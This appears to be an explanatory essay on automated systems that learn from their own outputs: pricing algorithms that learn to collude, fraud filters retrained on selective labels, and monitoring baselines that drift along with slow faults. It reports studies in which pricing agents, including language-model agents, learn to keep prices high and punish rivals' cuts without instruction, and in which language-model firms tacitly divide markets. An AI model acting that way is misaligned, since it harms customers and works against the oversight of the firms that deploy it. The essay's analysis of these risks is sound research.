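High prices don't prove collusion, since the sellers might have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. To check, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned policy. In a typical case, both sellers had been charging 1.78. The rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

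They also removed the conditions that make punishment work. A seller must remember past prices to punish a cut, and punishment deters a seller only if it gives enough weight to future profits. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than they would under competition on such a coarse price grid. Lowering the discount factor, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from 85% to 16%. Memory length mattered just as much as the discount factor, although it is a technical setting and not part of the objective.

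### Three policies for the same objective

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) simplified this market in *Artificial Collusion* so that they could examine every possible policy. Each seller could charge only 1.47 or 1.93. If they charged different prices, the seller with the lower price earned 0.368 and the other earned 0.118. With a memory of one period, there are four possible states and therefore 2⁴ = 16 policies.

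Three of these policies are the best response to a rival using the same policy when δ is 0.95 and the sellers no longer experiment much. The last column shows how many of 1,000 simulated pairs ended up using each policy.

| Policy | What the seller does | Prices when both use it | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Charges the low price whatever happened before | Low | 3.6% |
| Grim trigger | Charges the high price only if both did so last time | High until one seller cuts, then low for good | 2.4% |
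| Win-stay, lose-shift | Charges the high price if both prices were the same last time, and otherwise the low one | High, with one period of low prices after a cut | 41% |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a seller that undercuts its rival gains 0.368 − 0.338 = 0.030 at once. Both then charge the low price for one period, which costs the seller 0.338 − 0.223 = 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting, so it loses about 0.08 overall. But if its rival always charges the low price, a seller earns 0.223 by doing the same and only 0.118 by charging the high price. The instruction to maximise profit is therefore compatible with both win-stay, lose-shift and always charging the low price.

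About 53% of the pairs settled on combinations in which at least one seller could have done better, and some of these combinations had high prices. All 1,000 pairs had the same objective and settings, so only chance during learning determined whether a pair became competitive or collusive.

Whether the sellers colluded depended largely on how quickly experimentation faded. In the runs above, with β at 0.0001, close to half the pairs reached one of the two collusive policies. When den Boer and colleagues made experimentation fade a hundred times faster, only about 1% did. A manager who approved the objective would probably regard this setting as a detail for engineers.

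### Whether this could happen in a real market

Den Boer and colleagues think these simulations give competition authorities no reason for alarm, partly because the algorithms learn so slowly. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Collusion cannot become profitable until the rival has mostly stopped choosing prices at random, because a random rival neither rewards high prices nor punishes low ones. In the two-price market, the win-stay, lose-shift policy did not become workable until period 12,308.

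Experimenting is also expensive. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that simulated sellers can try bad prices for free, while a real firm might go bankrupt or replace its managers before it had experimented for as long.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. The firms must also keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried performed better. The researchers think competitors that synchronised so closely would probably need an explicit cartel agreement, but they accept that firms could use pricing software to carry one out.

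Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that learning takes a long time and suggested that firms could train their programs in simulation first. To test this, they took sellers that had learned to collude and gave them new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes a study in which collusion broke down when the policies moved from training to the market. The review also found little evidence that firms commonly set prices with Q-learning.

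These objections are strong against Q-learning but weaker against newer methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs.

Language models can skip the long training because they already have general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The person who writes the objective may therefore influence which policy emerges without realising it.

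Collusion can also take a form that a study of prices alone would miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models sold several products and had a lasting memory. The firms divided the market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not reveal whether they used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred this from sudden changes in how they set prices. According to a summary with the same title by Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, the team measured how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather.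 They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, assuming that headquarters often helps with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 15%.

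Among stations that adopted the pricing software, margins rose only at those with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted it. This suggests that the software reduced competition, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. The size of the effect is less certain. Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% in markets where all stations adopted, while MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives 30%.

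Once every station in a market had adopted a pricing program, each became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of its own, which resembles the punishment in the simulations. But the researchers could not see the programs or tell whether competing stations had bought the same one. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the stations or software firms. The German data are therefore stronger evidence that widespread adoption raised margins than that the programs learned to collude.

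### Zillow's offers for houses

A pricing system can also lose money for the firm that uses it. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought and resold houses. It relied partly on software to estimate what each house would sell for months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

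According to press reports and allegations in a shareholder lawsuit, Zillow's managers deliberately raised offers to buy more houses and limited the ability of pricing staff to correct the software's figures. If so, the losses resulted not only from a bad forecast but also from managers' decisions to give more weight to growth and restrict the staff who might have noticed that Zillow was overpaying.

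A price forecast that is right on average can still cause losses for a firm that buys houses. Suppose that half of the firm's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept only the high offers, the firm overpays by 5% on every house it buys. A reviewer who checked all the offers together would find no bias, and would have to check the accepted offers separately to see the problem.

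### RealPage and the law

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors. If two firms independently adopt programs that learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Clark and Ershov write that independently adopting such software would not break the law in most countries. High prices alone are not illegal either, and courts have usually looked for evidence that competitors communicated.

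The American case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, fits existing law more easily because it concerned information that competing landlords shared. The Justice Department and several states alleged that landlords gave the company confidential data, which it used to help them raise rents together. A program may have calculated each rent, but people decided to pool the data and follow the recommendations, so a court could examine those decisions.

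A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage must stop using confidential data from competing landlords to help set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. The terms the department proposed in November 2025 also restricted the data on which RealPage could train its models and required the company to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions. These terms regulate the software's inputs and design without specifying what rents it may recommend.

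Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states want to continue their own cases despite the federal settlement. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026. Because these cases were settled, they did not establish how much the software had raised rents or whether it had done so unlawfully.

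Some states have also changed their laws. Since January 2026, California has explicitly prohibited firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law defines a shared algorithm as one that at least two parties use and that draws on competitors' data, so it would not cover two sellers that each trained their own program, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with algorithms that coordinate prices using data from several owners. It applies only to housing, so it would not cover petrol stations. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court on free-speech grounds.

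### Finding out which policy a program has learned

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspected firm's program and test it in a simulation of the firm's market. Clark and Ershov propose running such tests before release and flagging programs that respond to a rival's price cuts in a way that keeps prices high.

A single forced price cut reveals little about whether pricing algorithms are colluding, because a competitive shop would also match a rival's discount. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both respond with a low price, so only the period after that distinguishes them. Den Boer and colleagues show that policies without collusion can produce the same fall and recovery in prices as collusive ones.

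The tester therefore has to find out whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. One way is to retrain the program without any memory of past prices and see whether it charges much less. For a small Q-learning seller, the tester can also read its response in all 225 states and calculate whether a rival could earn more by undercutting it. A tester can't read every response of a language model, because it can receive far too many different inputs. For sellers that use neural networks, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) develops a way to interpret the pattern they have learned.

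Even a good test for punishment may miss some harmful policies. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated traders in financial markets reached collusive profits in two ways. Under some conditions, the traders responded to suspicious price movements, much as the simulated sellers responded to price cuts. Under others, they earned high profits without such a strategy because of a bias in how they learned. A regulator who looked only for punishment could clear the traders with the learning bias, although their effect on the market was similar.

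The result of a test can also depend on the opponent. Calvano and colleagues' sellers looked nearly competitive just after meeting new partners, so a short test against an unfamiliar program could pass a seller that would soon collude. The test has to continue until prices settle, and the tester has to repeat it with different opponents and random starts. If 41% of runs end in win-stay, lose-shift, there is about a 7% chance that it won't appear in any of five independent runs. That chance rises to 89% for grim trigger if only 2.4% of runs end in it.

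A program that keeps learning after release may adopt a policy that never appeared in the test. A price cap would limit the harm without anyone having to identify the policy, though it would also allow collusion up to the cap. A firm could instead hide competitors' prices from its program, so that the program couldn't detect price cuts and punish them. But Calvano and colleagues cite research in which systems that ignored competitors underestimated how readily customers would leave, and charged too much by mistake.

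## Fraud models that retrain on the results of their own decisions

When a fraud filter blocks an honest payment, the mistake usually goes unrecorded because the payment never happens and nobody can dispute it, whereas a shop that sets the wrong price still finds out how much it sold. If the filter later retrains on past outcomes, its own decisions will have determined which outcomes exist. This is the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case, here "fraud" or "honest". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with stating it formally for machine learning in 2017, and compares it to an older problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test further.

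### From one payment to the next model

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes the usual steps in screening a card payment. When a customer pays, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. If a payment passes these checks, which take milliseconds, the bank authorises it. A learned model and more hand-written rules score it shortly afterwards, and the riskiest payments become alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders, record each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and block any stolen card. Some newer systems text the cardholder instead, which gets more replies and gets them faster, but could damage customers' trust.

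Investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day. For other payments, the bank relies on customers to report charges they did not make, which can take weeks. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, explain that the bank counts a payment as legitimate after a set number of days without a complaint. Unnoticed fraud therefore enters the training data labeled as legitimate. The bank usually retrains the model once a day on the labels it has received.

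In this design, the model scores payments after they have gone through, so nearly all of them eventually get a label. A filter that refuses payments in advance, as Stripe's does, can stop the first fraudulent payment but loses the labels for the payments it refuses. A bank's choice of when the model acts therefore also affects how much the bank can learn about the model's mistakes.

### How payments and fraud change

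Fraud models go out of date for several reasons. Customers buy more, and buy different things, before Christmas. This does not necessarily change the chance that a given payment is fraudulent, so it is not strictly concept drift, although fraud researchers often call it that. That chance does change if fraud becomes more common overall, or if thieves adopt habits that used to suggest an honest customer, such as making several small purchases. The change can be sudden, as when criminals obtain a batch of card numbers, or gradual, and some patterns disappear and return each year. Thieves also adapt to what the filter has learned, so retraining causes some of the drift that makes the next retraining necessary.

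A fraud model's performance can change sharply within a month. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Qu, Wang and colleagues at eBay (2026), reports tests of models on a large online payment system. When the system's existing model flagged enough payments to catch 80% of fraud by value, fraud made up 61% of the flagged value in April 2026 and 19% in May.

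### Two kinds of label, two models

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. The usual method combined both kinds of label in one training set, where millions of older labels outnumbered the few recent ones from investigators. The two kinds also describe different payments, since investigators look only at those the model has flagged as risky.

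The researchers instead trained one model on investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores. In the table, alert precision is the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent. The last column is the chance that a model ranks a random fraudulent payment above a random honest one.

| Training data | Alert precision, 2013 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–15 |
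|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds in one model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Separate models, averaged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Immediate labels for every payment (not possible in practice) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Separating the labels raised alert precision from 0.54 to 0.75 in the earlier data and from 0.61 to 0.77 in the later data. The model trained only on investigators' labels did nearly as well on alerts, so a bank that measured only alert precision would miss that this model was the worst at ranking payments overall. It ranked them poorly because it had learned from so few ordinary payments.

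Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in investigators' labels by reweighting, giving more influence to the kinds of payment that the sample under-represents. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.59 in the earlier data and to 0.68 in the later data, although this test also used a different version of the algorithm. According to the researchers, investigators mostly check likely frauds, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases the model needed to recognise.

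### Updating a model without starting again

Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, compared two ways of keeping a model up to date. Retraining builds a new model from the last two months of payments, while incremental learning adjusts the existing model using only the newest payments. They used about 50 million payments from Worldline and tested each method over 70 days.

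About 20.4% of the 100 riskiest alerts each day were correct when they came from a neural network that never changed, compared with about 22.8% for one retrained daily and about 23.2% for one updated incrementally each day. Retraining once a month did no better than leaving the network alone. On the main measure, daily retraining and daily incremental updates were statistically equivalent. Retraining took 180 times as long, but that was still only about a minute and a half, so speed was hardly decisive. Retraining also requires a bank to store two months of customers' payment data, which data protection law may restrict.

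Neural networks that learn incrementally can lose patterns that have not appeared for a while, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A fraud trick from last December might then work again this year. *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 13 methods by updating a network and then retesting it on data from earlier days. The most accurate method was correct on 26.2% of the top 100 alerts but forgot a lot. The researchers and Worldline's specialists preferred a group of networks with every layer frozen except the last, which was correct on 25.4% and forgot less. Some days' data persistently misled the ordinary incremental network, and the frozen layers limited that damage.

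That preference depended on a human judgement that precision mattered most and that forgetting should only decide between methods with similar precision. Five months of data also could not show whether a network would recognise fraud the following Christmas. Worldline was still considering continual learning for production at the time, while Amazon already uses it in FraudFox.

### Deciding when to retrain

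A bank can retrain on a schedule or wait until a drift detector signals a change. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks a model's error rate p over n cases and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p) / n), the amount by which chance typically moves p. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s reaches two stored standard errors above the stored p, and signals drift at three. If the stored p is 2%, measured over 10,000 cases, the stored s is 0.14 percentage points, so DDM signals drift when the current p + s reaches 2.42%. The bank then trains a new model on the cases that arrived since the warning.

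Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window grows while little changes and shrinks after a shift, so nobody has to set its length in advance. Drift detectors such as ADWIN work best for sudden changes. The 2021 Worldline study favored continuous updates because several small drifts occur every day.

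Both detectors usually monitor errors, so they need labels. If labels take a week, the alarm comes at least a week late, and for errors on refused payments the alarm may never come. For example, if honest payments rise from 20% to 60% of those the filter refuses, the error rate on approved payments stays the same and neither detector responds.

Other monitors compare the payments themselves, which requires no labels. The population stability index sorts scores into bands and sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) across the bands. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that firms commonly treat a value above 0.2 as drift. If the low, middle and high bands used to contain 90%, 8% and 2% of payments and now contain 80%, 14% and 6%, the index is about 0.09, which triggers no alarm even though the share of high-risk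 payments has tripled.

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a monitor called SAMM that also works without labels. It lists the payments and features that best explain each alarm, so an analyst can judge whether a popular sale or an attack caused it. The researchers ran SAMM on five fraud datasets with over 22 million payments and sent 100 of its reports to specialists, who considered the detected events useful. The researchers worked for Feedzai, which planned to add SAMM to the fraud software it sells. The specialists' judgments of the reports also cannot show how many changes SAMM missed. If thieves copy honest customers closely enough, the payments look the same as before and only labels reveal the difference.

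### How a wrong refusal survives retraining

Suppose a filter handles 1,000 payments a month from tourists and refuses any payment with at least a 10% chance of fraud. During an attack, 30% of tourists' payments are fraudulent, so the filter learns to refuse them all. When the attack ends, the true rate drops to 2%, but the filter still refuses all 1,000 payments, 980 of them honest. None of the refused payments produces a label showing whether it was fraudulent. What the next model learns depends on how the firm treats those refusals.

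| Treatment of refused payments | Fraud rate the next model learns for tourists | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out but keeps data from the attack | 30% | Refuses all tourists |
| Counts them as fraud | 100% | Refuses all tourists, with more confidence |
| Leaves them out after data from the attack have expired | None, because no examples remain | Depends on which other payments look similar |

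If the firm keeps the old data or counts refusals as fraud, the next model repeats the mistake. If the old data have expired, the model might accept tourists again, even if the attack were still going on. Some refused customers complain, which gives the firm a label, but others use another card or shop elsewhere.

Retraining usually corrects the opposite mistake, accepting fraudulent payments. If the filter accepts a kind of payment that is 30% fraudulent, cardholders complain within weeks and the next model learns to refuse it. Retraining can therefore add new wrong refusals without removing old ones, while the firm's reports show fraud losses falling.

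Losing examples can also make the whole model worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe, Manapat describes training a new fraud model a year after the first, with the same features and algorithm. The new model performed much worse. He attributes this mainly to the first model changing the data by blocking payments, rather than to fraudsters changing their methods.

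The same problem can affect newer products. In 2026 Stripe offered merchants a score estimating how likely a payment is to come from a malicious bot. A merchant that refuses high-scoring payments may also refuse some from shopping agents that customers have authorised, and would have no payment outcomes to show which ones those were.

### Letting some refused payments through

To fix this, Stripe let a random share of these payments through and observed the outcome. In Manapat's example, the filter normally blocks payments that score above 50 but lets 5% of them pass. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so the firm gives it a weight of 20 when training and testing models. Suppose 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50. The firm lets 5,000 through and 4,000 prove fraudulent, so it estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent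 payments score below 50, the blocking rule identifies 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. One in five of the payments it selects for blocking is honest.

A 5% sample of the tourists' payments is 50 a month, with about one fraud. After weighting, that becomes 20 frauds in 1,000, or 2%, and the next model can stop refusing the tourists' payments. At £100 per fraud, the firm loses about £100 to discover its mistake. If the attack were still going on, the firm would let through about 15 frauds in the same sample, at a cost of £1,500. Small samples are also unreliable. With a true rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 payments include no fraud.

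Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This gets more information from a limited budget for fraud losses. But a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of being let through has a weight of 10,000, and he shows that a few such payments made Stripe's performance measures jump. Stripe also has to treat all attempts in one checkout session together, because a thief may try the same card repeatedly.

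Reweighting works here because the firm knows the chance it gave each payment of going through. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used payments that investigators had picked because they looked risky, so they had to estimate each payment's chance of being picked. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing labels on a kind of payment that nobody checks. They considered random checks unrealistic because investigators would ignore requests to examine payments that were probably honest. Stripe's method takes no investigator time, since customers' disputes supply the labels, but it costs money because some of the payments it lets through are fraudulent.

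*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports a similar problem in simulations of insurance claims. An insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted risk could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, no matter how long it continued. Choosing claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be chosen, appeared to solve this.

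Random samples also raise questions of fairness. In Manapat's example of a disputed purchase, the merchant bears the loss. A payment company that lets risky payments through to improve its model may therefore be experimenting at merchants' expense, unless it compensates them. Two tourists who behave identically may also get different decisions by chance, although the filter would refuse both without the sample. If the filter refuses only 40 payments a month from a small group, a 5% sample includes about two of them, too few to reveal a mistake. The company could sample that group more heavily, but it would then accept more fraud from it.

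Extra authentication costs less than letting a payment through unchecked. Stripe can require it for medium-risk payments, which gives honest customers a chance to complete the purchase. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, the company uses authentication results and disputes as early signs that a model is getting worse. Payments that the filter refuses outright still produce no label.

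### Estimating the missing outcomes

Qu and colleagues tried to learn from blocked payments without letting any through. They trained a policy on about 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones. A language model wrote the policy's reward, which depended on the actual outcome for approved payments and mainly on a newer risk model's score for blocked ones.

On payments from April to July 2026, the policy's precision was on average 6.8 percentage points higher than the existing model's and 3.4 points higher than that of a policy trained only on approved payments. The researchers ran the test offline and could calculate precision only where they knew the outcome, so the test cannot show whether the policy was right about the kinds of payment that the old system always blocked. Fraud models normally learn from approved payments alone, so the newer risk model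 may have been trained on little direct evidence about blocked ones. Qu and colleagues warn that their method can pass on the old system's bias.

The reward was readable code, and it contains choices that the precision figures do not show. The researchers' instructions described buyers returning after a long absence as historically over-blocked, yet the code set a lower threshold for blocking them (0.50) than for blocking regular buyers (0.70). It also added a flat bonus for blocking before authorisation, which can reward a block that the threshold alone would not justify. For a returning buyer with a score of 0.40, blocking earns 0.5 before weighting, while letting the payment pass both checks earns 0.28 if the score stays the same. Qu and colleagues call for human review, a way for buyers to seek redress, and monitoring of how the system treats different groups.

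### How much checking automation requires

Even a good sample only shows what the risk was in the past. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels cannot guarantee the current risk of an automatic decision unless someone assumes a limit on how fast that risk can change. This is because two situations can produce identical records so far and differ completely in the outcomes still to come.

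Deng proposes sending a random share of payments to investigators. Software may act alone on a range of scores only if

(upper estimate of past error rate) + (assumed change per day × average age of labels in days) ≤ risk limit.

In one example, investigators had checked 6,643 low-scoring payments and found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the upper estimate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve such payments automatically. The labels were 15.2 days old on average, and Deng assumed the fraud rate had not changed since. If it could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the same evidence would not have justified automatic approval.

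In Deng's tests on one set of online payments, people had to review 27.0% of payments when random checks covered 5%, 23.2% when they covered 10%, and 37.6% when they covered 30%. With too few checks, the software could not act alone on many payments, and with too many, the checks took up investigators' time. The evidence justified automatic blocking in a dataset of blockchain transactions, but never in either of the two payment datasets. Deng simulated the checks on public data that already had labels, so the tests do not show how well investigators would carry them out.

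The assumed rate of change matters a great deal. In another simulation, when Deng set it to half its true value, the rule approved unsafe automation in up to 61% of trials, compared with at most about 4% when the rate was correct. People have to choose the rate, and a record of past payments may be too sparse to help them.

### Decisions that stay with people

The number of cards investigators can check affects both how much fraud they catch and what the model learns. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' earlier data, raising capacity from 100 to 300 cards a day increased precision from 40% to 48% of the best achievable. A manager who cuts the team therefore also reduces the supply of recent labels. People also set the costs of each kind of error, which determine the threshold. A firm that never measures wrong refusals can easily underestimate their cost.

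The size of the random sample determines how accurately the firm can estimate the share of those refusals that are mistakes. If a fifth are mistakes, a sample of about 250 payments estimates that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,540. Since four in five of these payments are fraudulent, letting them through at £100 each would lose roughly £20,000 with the smaller sample and £123,000 with the larger. Someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth about £100,000, counting its value to the honest customers whom the filter refuses.

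To show that these decisions are enough to control the system, a firm could set a maximum rate of wrong refusals in advance and use the sample to check whether the rate for each large group of customers stays within it. The firm would also have to show that a bad result leads to a correction. In a test copy, engineers could make the filter refuse a harmless group of customers and count how many rounds of retraining pass before it accepts them again. The copy would need the same delays and sampling rate as the live system. The engineers would know the outcome of every payment in the test but reveal outcomes only for payments the filter lets through.

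## Monitoring systems that learn what counts as normal

Software that monitors servers can record how long every request took, but the record doesn't show which times were acceptable. Many monitoring systems therefore estimate normal behaviour from recent measurements. This estimate is called a baseline, and the system raises an alert when a new measurement is too far from it. The method works well for sudden faults, but if a service gets worse gradually, the system may miss the fault because the recent measurements already include it and the baseline moves with them.

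### Why operations teams gave up fixed limits

A company that tracks 20 measurements on each of 500 servers would have to choose 10,000 thresholds, and if each produced one false alert a month, the team would receive about 330 a day. O'Reilly's *Practical Anomaly Detection for Monitoring* lists the usual reasons for wanting an alternative to fixed thresholds: machines differ, workloads change, and the same threshold can give false alerts at some hours and miss problems at others. For example, a website might handle 10,000 requests a minute at noon and 500 at 3 a.m. An alert for fewer than 400 requests a minute would correctly stay silent on a normal night, but it would also stay silent if the site lost nine-tenths of its noon traffic, because 1,000 requests a minute would remain.

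False alerts waste time. An urgent alert, or page, also interrupts an engineer's work or sleep. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that people who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

Cloud providers now sell baselines as a standard feature. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, trains its model on up to two weeks of data and looks for trends and hourly, daily and weekly patterns. In June 2026, Microsoft extended its version, called dynamic thresholds, to alerts based on log searches (Redmond Magazine, 2026).

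### From past measurements to a threshold

The simplest baseline is a moving average with a band around it. If recent response times average 200 milliseconds (ms) with a standard deviation of 15 ms, a band of three standard deviations runs from 155 to 245 ms. Many systems give recent data more weight, for example with the rule

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's value.

A value of 230 ms would move a baseline of 200 ms to 203 ms.

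Holt-Winters forecasting, which dates from around 1960, keeps three running estimates: the current level, the trend, and the usual departure from the level at each point in the cycle. If, at 8 a.m. on a Monday, a site's traffic is at a level of 5,000 requests a minute and rising by 10 an hour, and traffic at 9 a.m. on Mondays is usually 3,000 above the level, the forecast for 9 a.m. is 8,010 requests a minute. Seasonal decomposition splits past data into a slow trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder, and the system raises an alert when the remainder is unusually large.

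These methods still need a rule for how large a departure is too large. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, derive one from the statistics of rare events, which engineers had used to decide how high to build Dutch sea dikes. Their method, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 measurements and a preliminary level t that 98% of them do not exceed. It fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining 2% do exceed t. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. The alert threshold is

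z = t + (σ / γ) × [(q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1],

where n is the number of measurements, N is the number above t, and q is the chance of a false alert that a person is willing to accept. With t = 300 ms, σ = 10 ms, γ = 0.1, n = 1,000, N = 20 and q = 0.001, the threshold is about 335 ms.

Each new measurement above z triggers an alert, and SPOT leaves it out of later calculations. A measurement between t and z counts as a normal extreme, so SPOT adds it to the data and recalculates z. In a test on network traffic, SPOT caught 86% of malicious activity with under 4% false positives. According to *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023), SPOT can also set thresholds for other detection methods.

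The person who configures SPOT now chooses q instead of z. For a metric measured once a minute, q = 0.001 allows about 1.4 false alerts a day, or about 14,000 a day across 10,000 such metrics. But q only limits how often the alert fires by chance, and does not reflect how long a customer will wait for a page to load.

The DSPOT variant subtracts the average of recent normal values before applying SPOT, so it can follow a measurement that drifts. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes that DSPOT adapts to slow changes in the average but does not model more complex patterns over time. Siffer and colleagues found that its upper threshold stayed too high after the pattern changed in satellite readings of a magnetic field, because the method kept every earlier peak. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

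### A delay that grows by 1% a day

Suppose a service normally answers in 200 ms, but a fault makes it 1% slower each day. The monitoring system updates its baseline daily with the rule above, giving each new day a weight of 0.1. It raises an alert if a day's response time is more than 20% above the previous day's baseline.

| Day | Delay | Baseline from the day before | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 ms | 200 ms | 1% |
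| 10 | 221 ms | 207 ms | 7% |
| 30 | 270 ms | 246 ms | 10% |
| 100 | 541 ms | 492 ms | 10% |

After 100 days the delay is 2.7 times what it was, and the alert has never fired. A fixed threshold 20% above the original delay would have fired on day 19. The baseline moves up each day by a tenth of the gap between it and the delay. Once the gap reaches 10%, that tenth equals 1% of the baseline, so the baseline rises as fast as the delay and the gap stops growing. In general, the gap settles at the daily growth rate divided by the weight given to each new day. An alert set at 20% would therefore miss any steady growth below 2% a day, and at 1.9% a day the delay grows more than sixfold in 100 days.

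A more sophisticated baseline can make this worse. Holt-Winters also learns the trend, so its forecast comes to include the deterioration. If new data has a weight of 0.1 for both level and trend, and there is no cycle, the delay settles only about 0.9% above the forecast.

A slower baseline would help, but it would also take longer to accept legitimate changes. With a weight of 0.03, the alert fires on day 28. But suppose the delay jumps by 50% and stays there for a legitimate reason, such as a new security check. The baseline with a weight of 0.1 would produce alerts for seven days before accepting the new level, and the slower one would do so for 23. If the rise were a fault instead, the faster baseline would turn off a correct alert after a week.

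Excluding unusual values from the baseline, as SPOT does, protects it from large faults that the system has already detected. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), long outages used to distort its learned thresholds well after they ended, and the software now detects them and removes them from training. In the example above, no day looked unusual, so there would be nothing to remove. A strict exclusion rule can also prevent the baseline from adjusting to a legitimate change. If such a change puts every new value above DSPOT's threshold, the method discards them all and never adapts.

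Engineers can limit how fast the threshold moves. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) caps the change at 5% per window of data. As with other rate limits, small changes can still add up over many windows.

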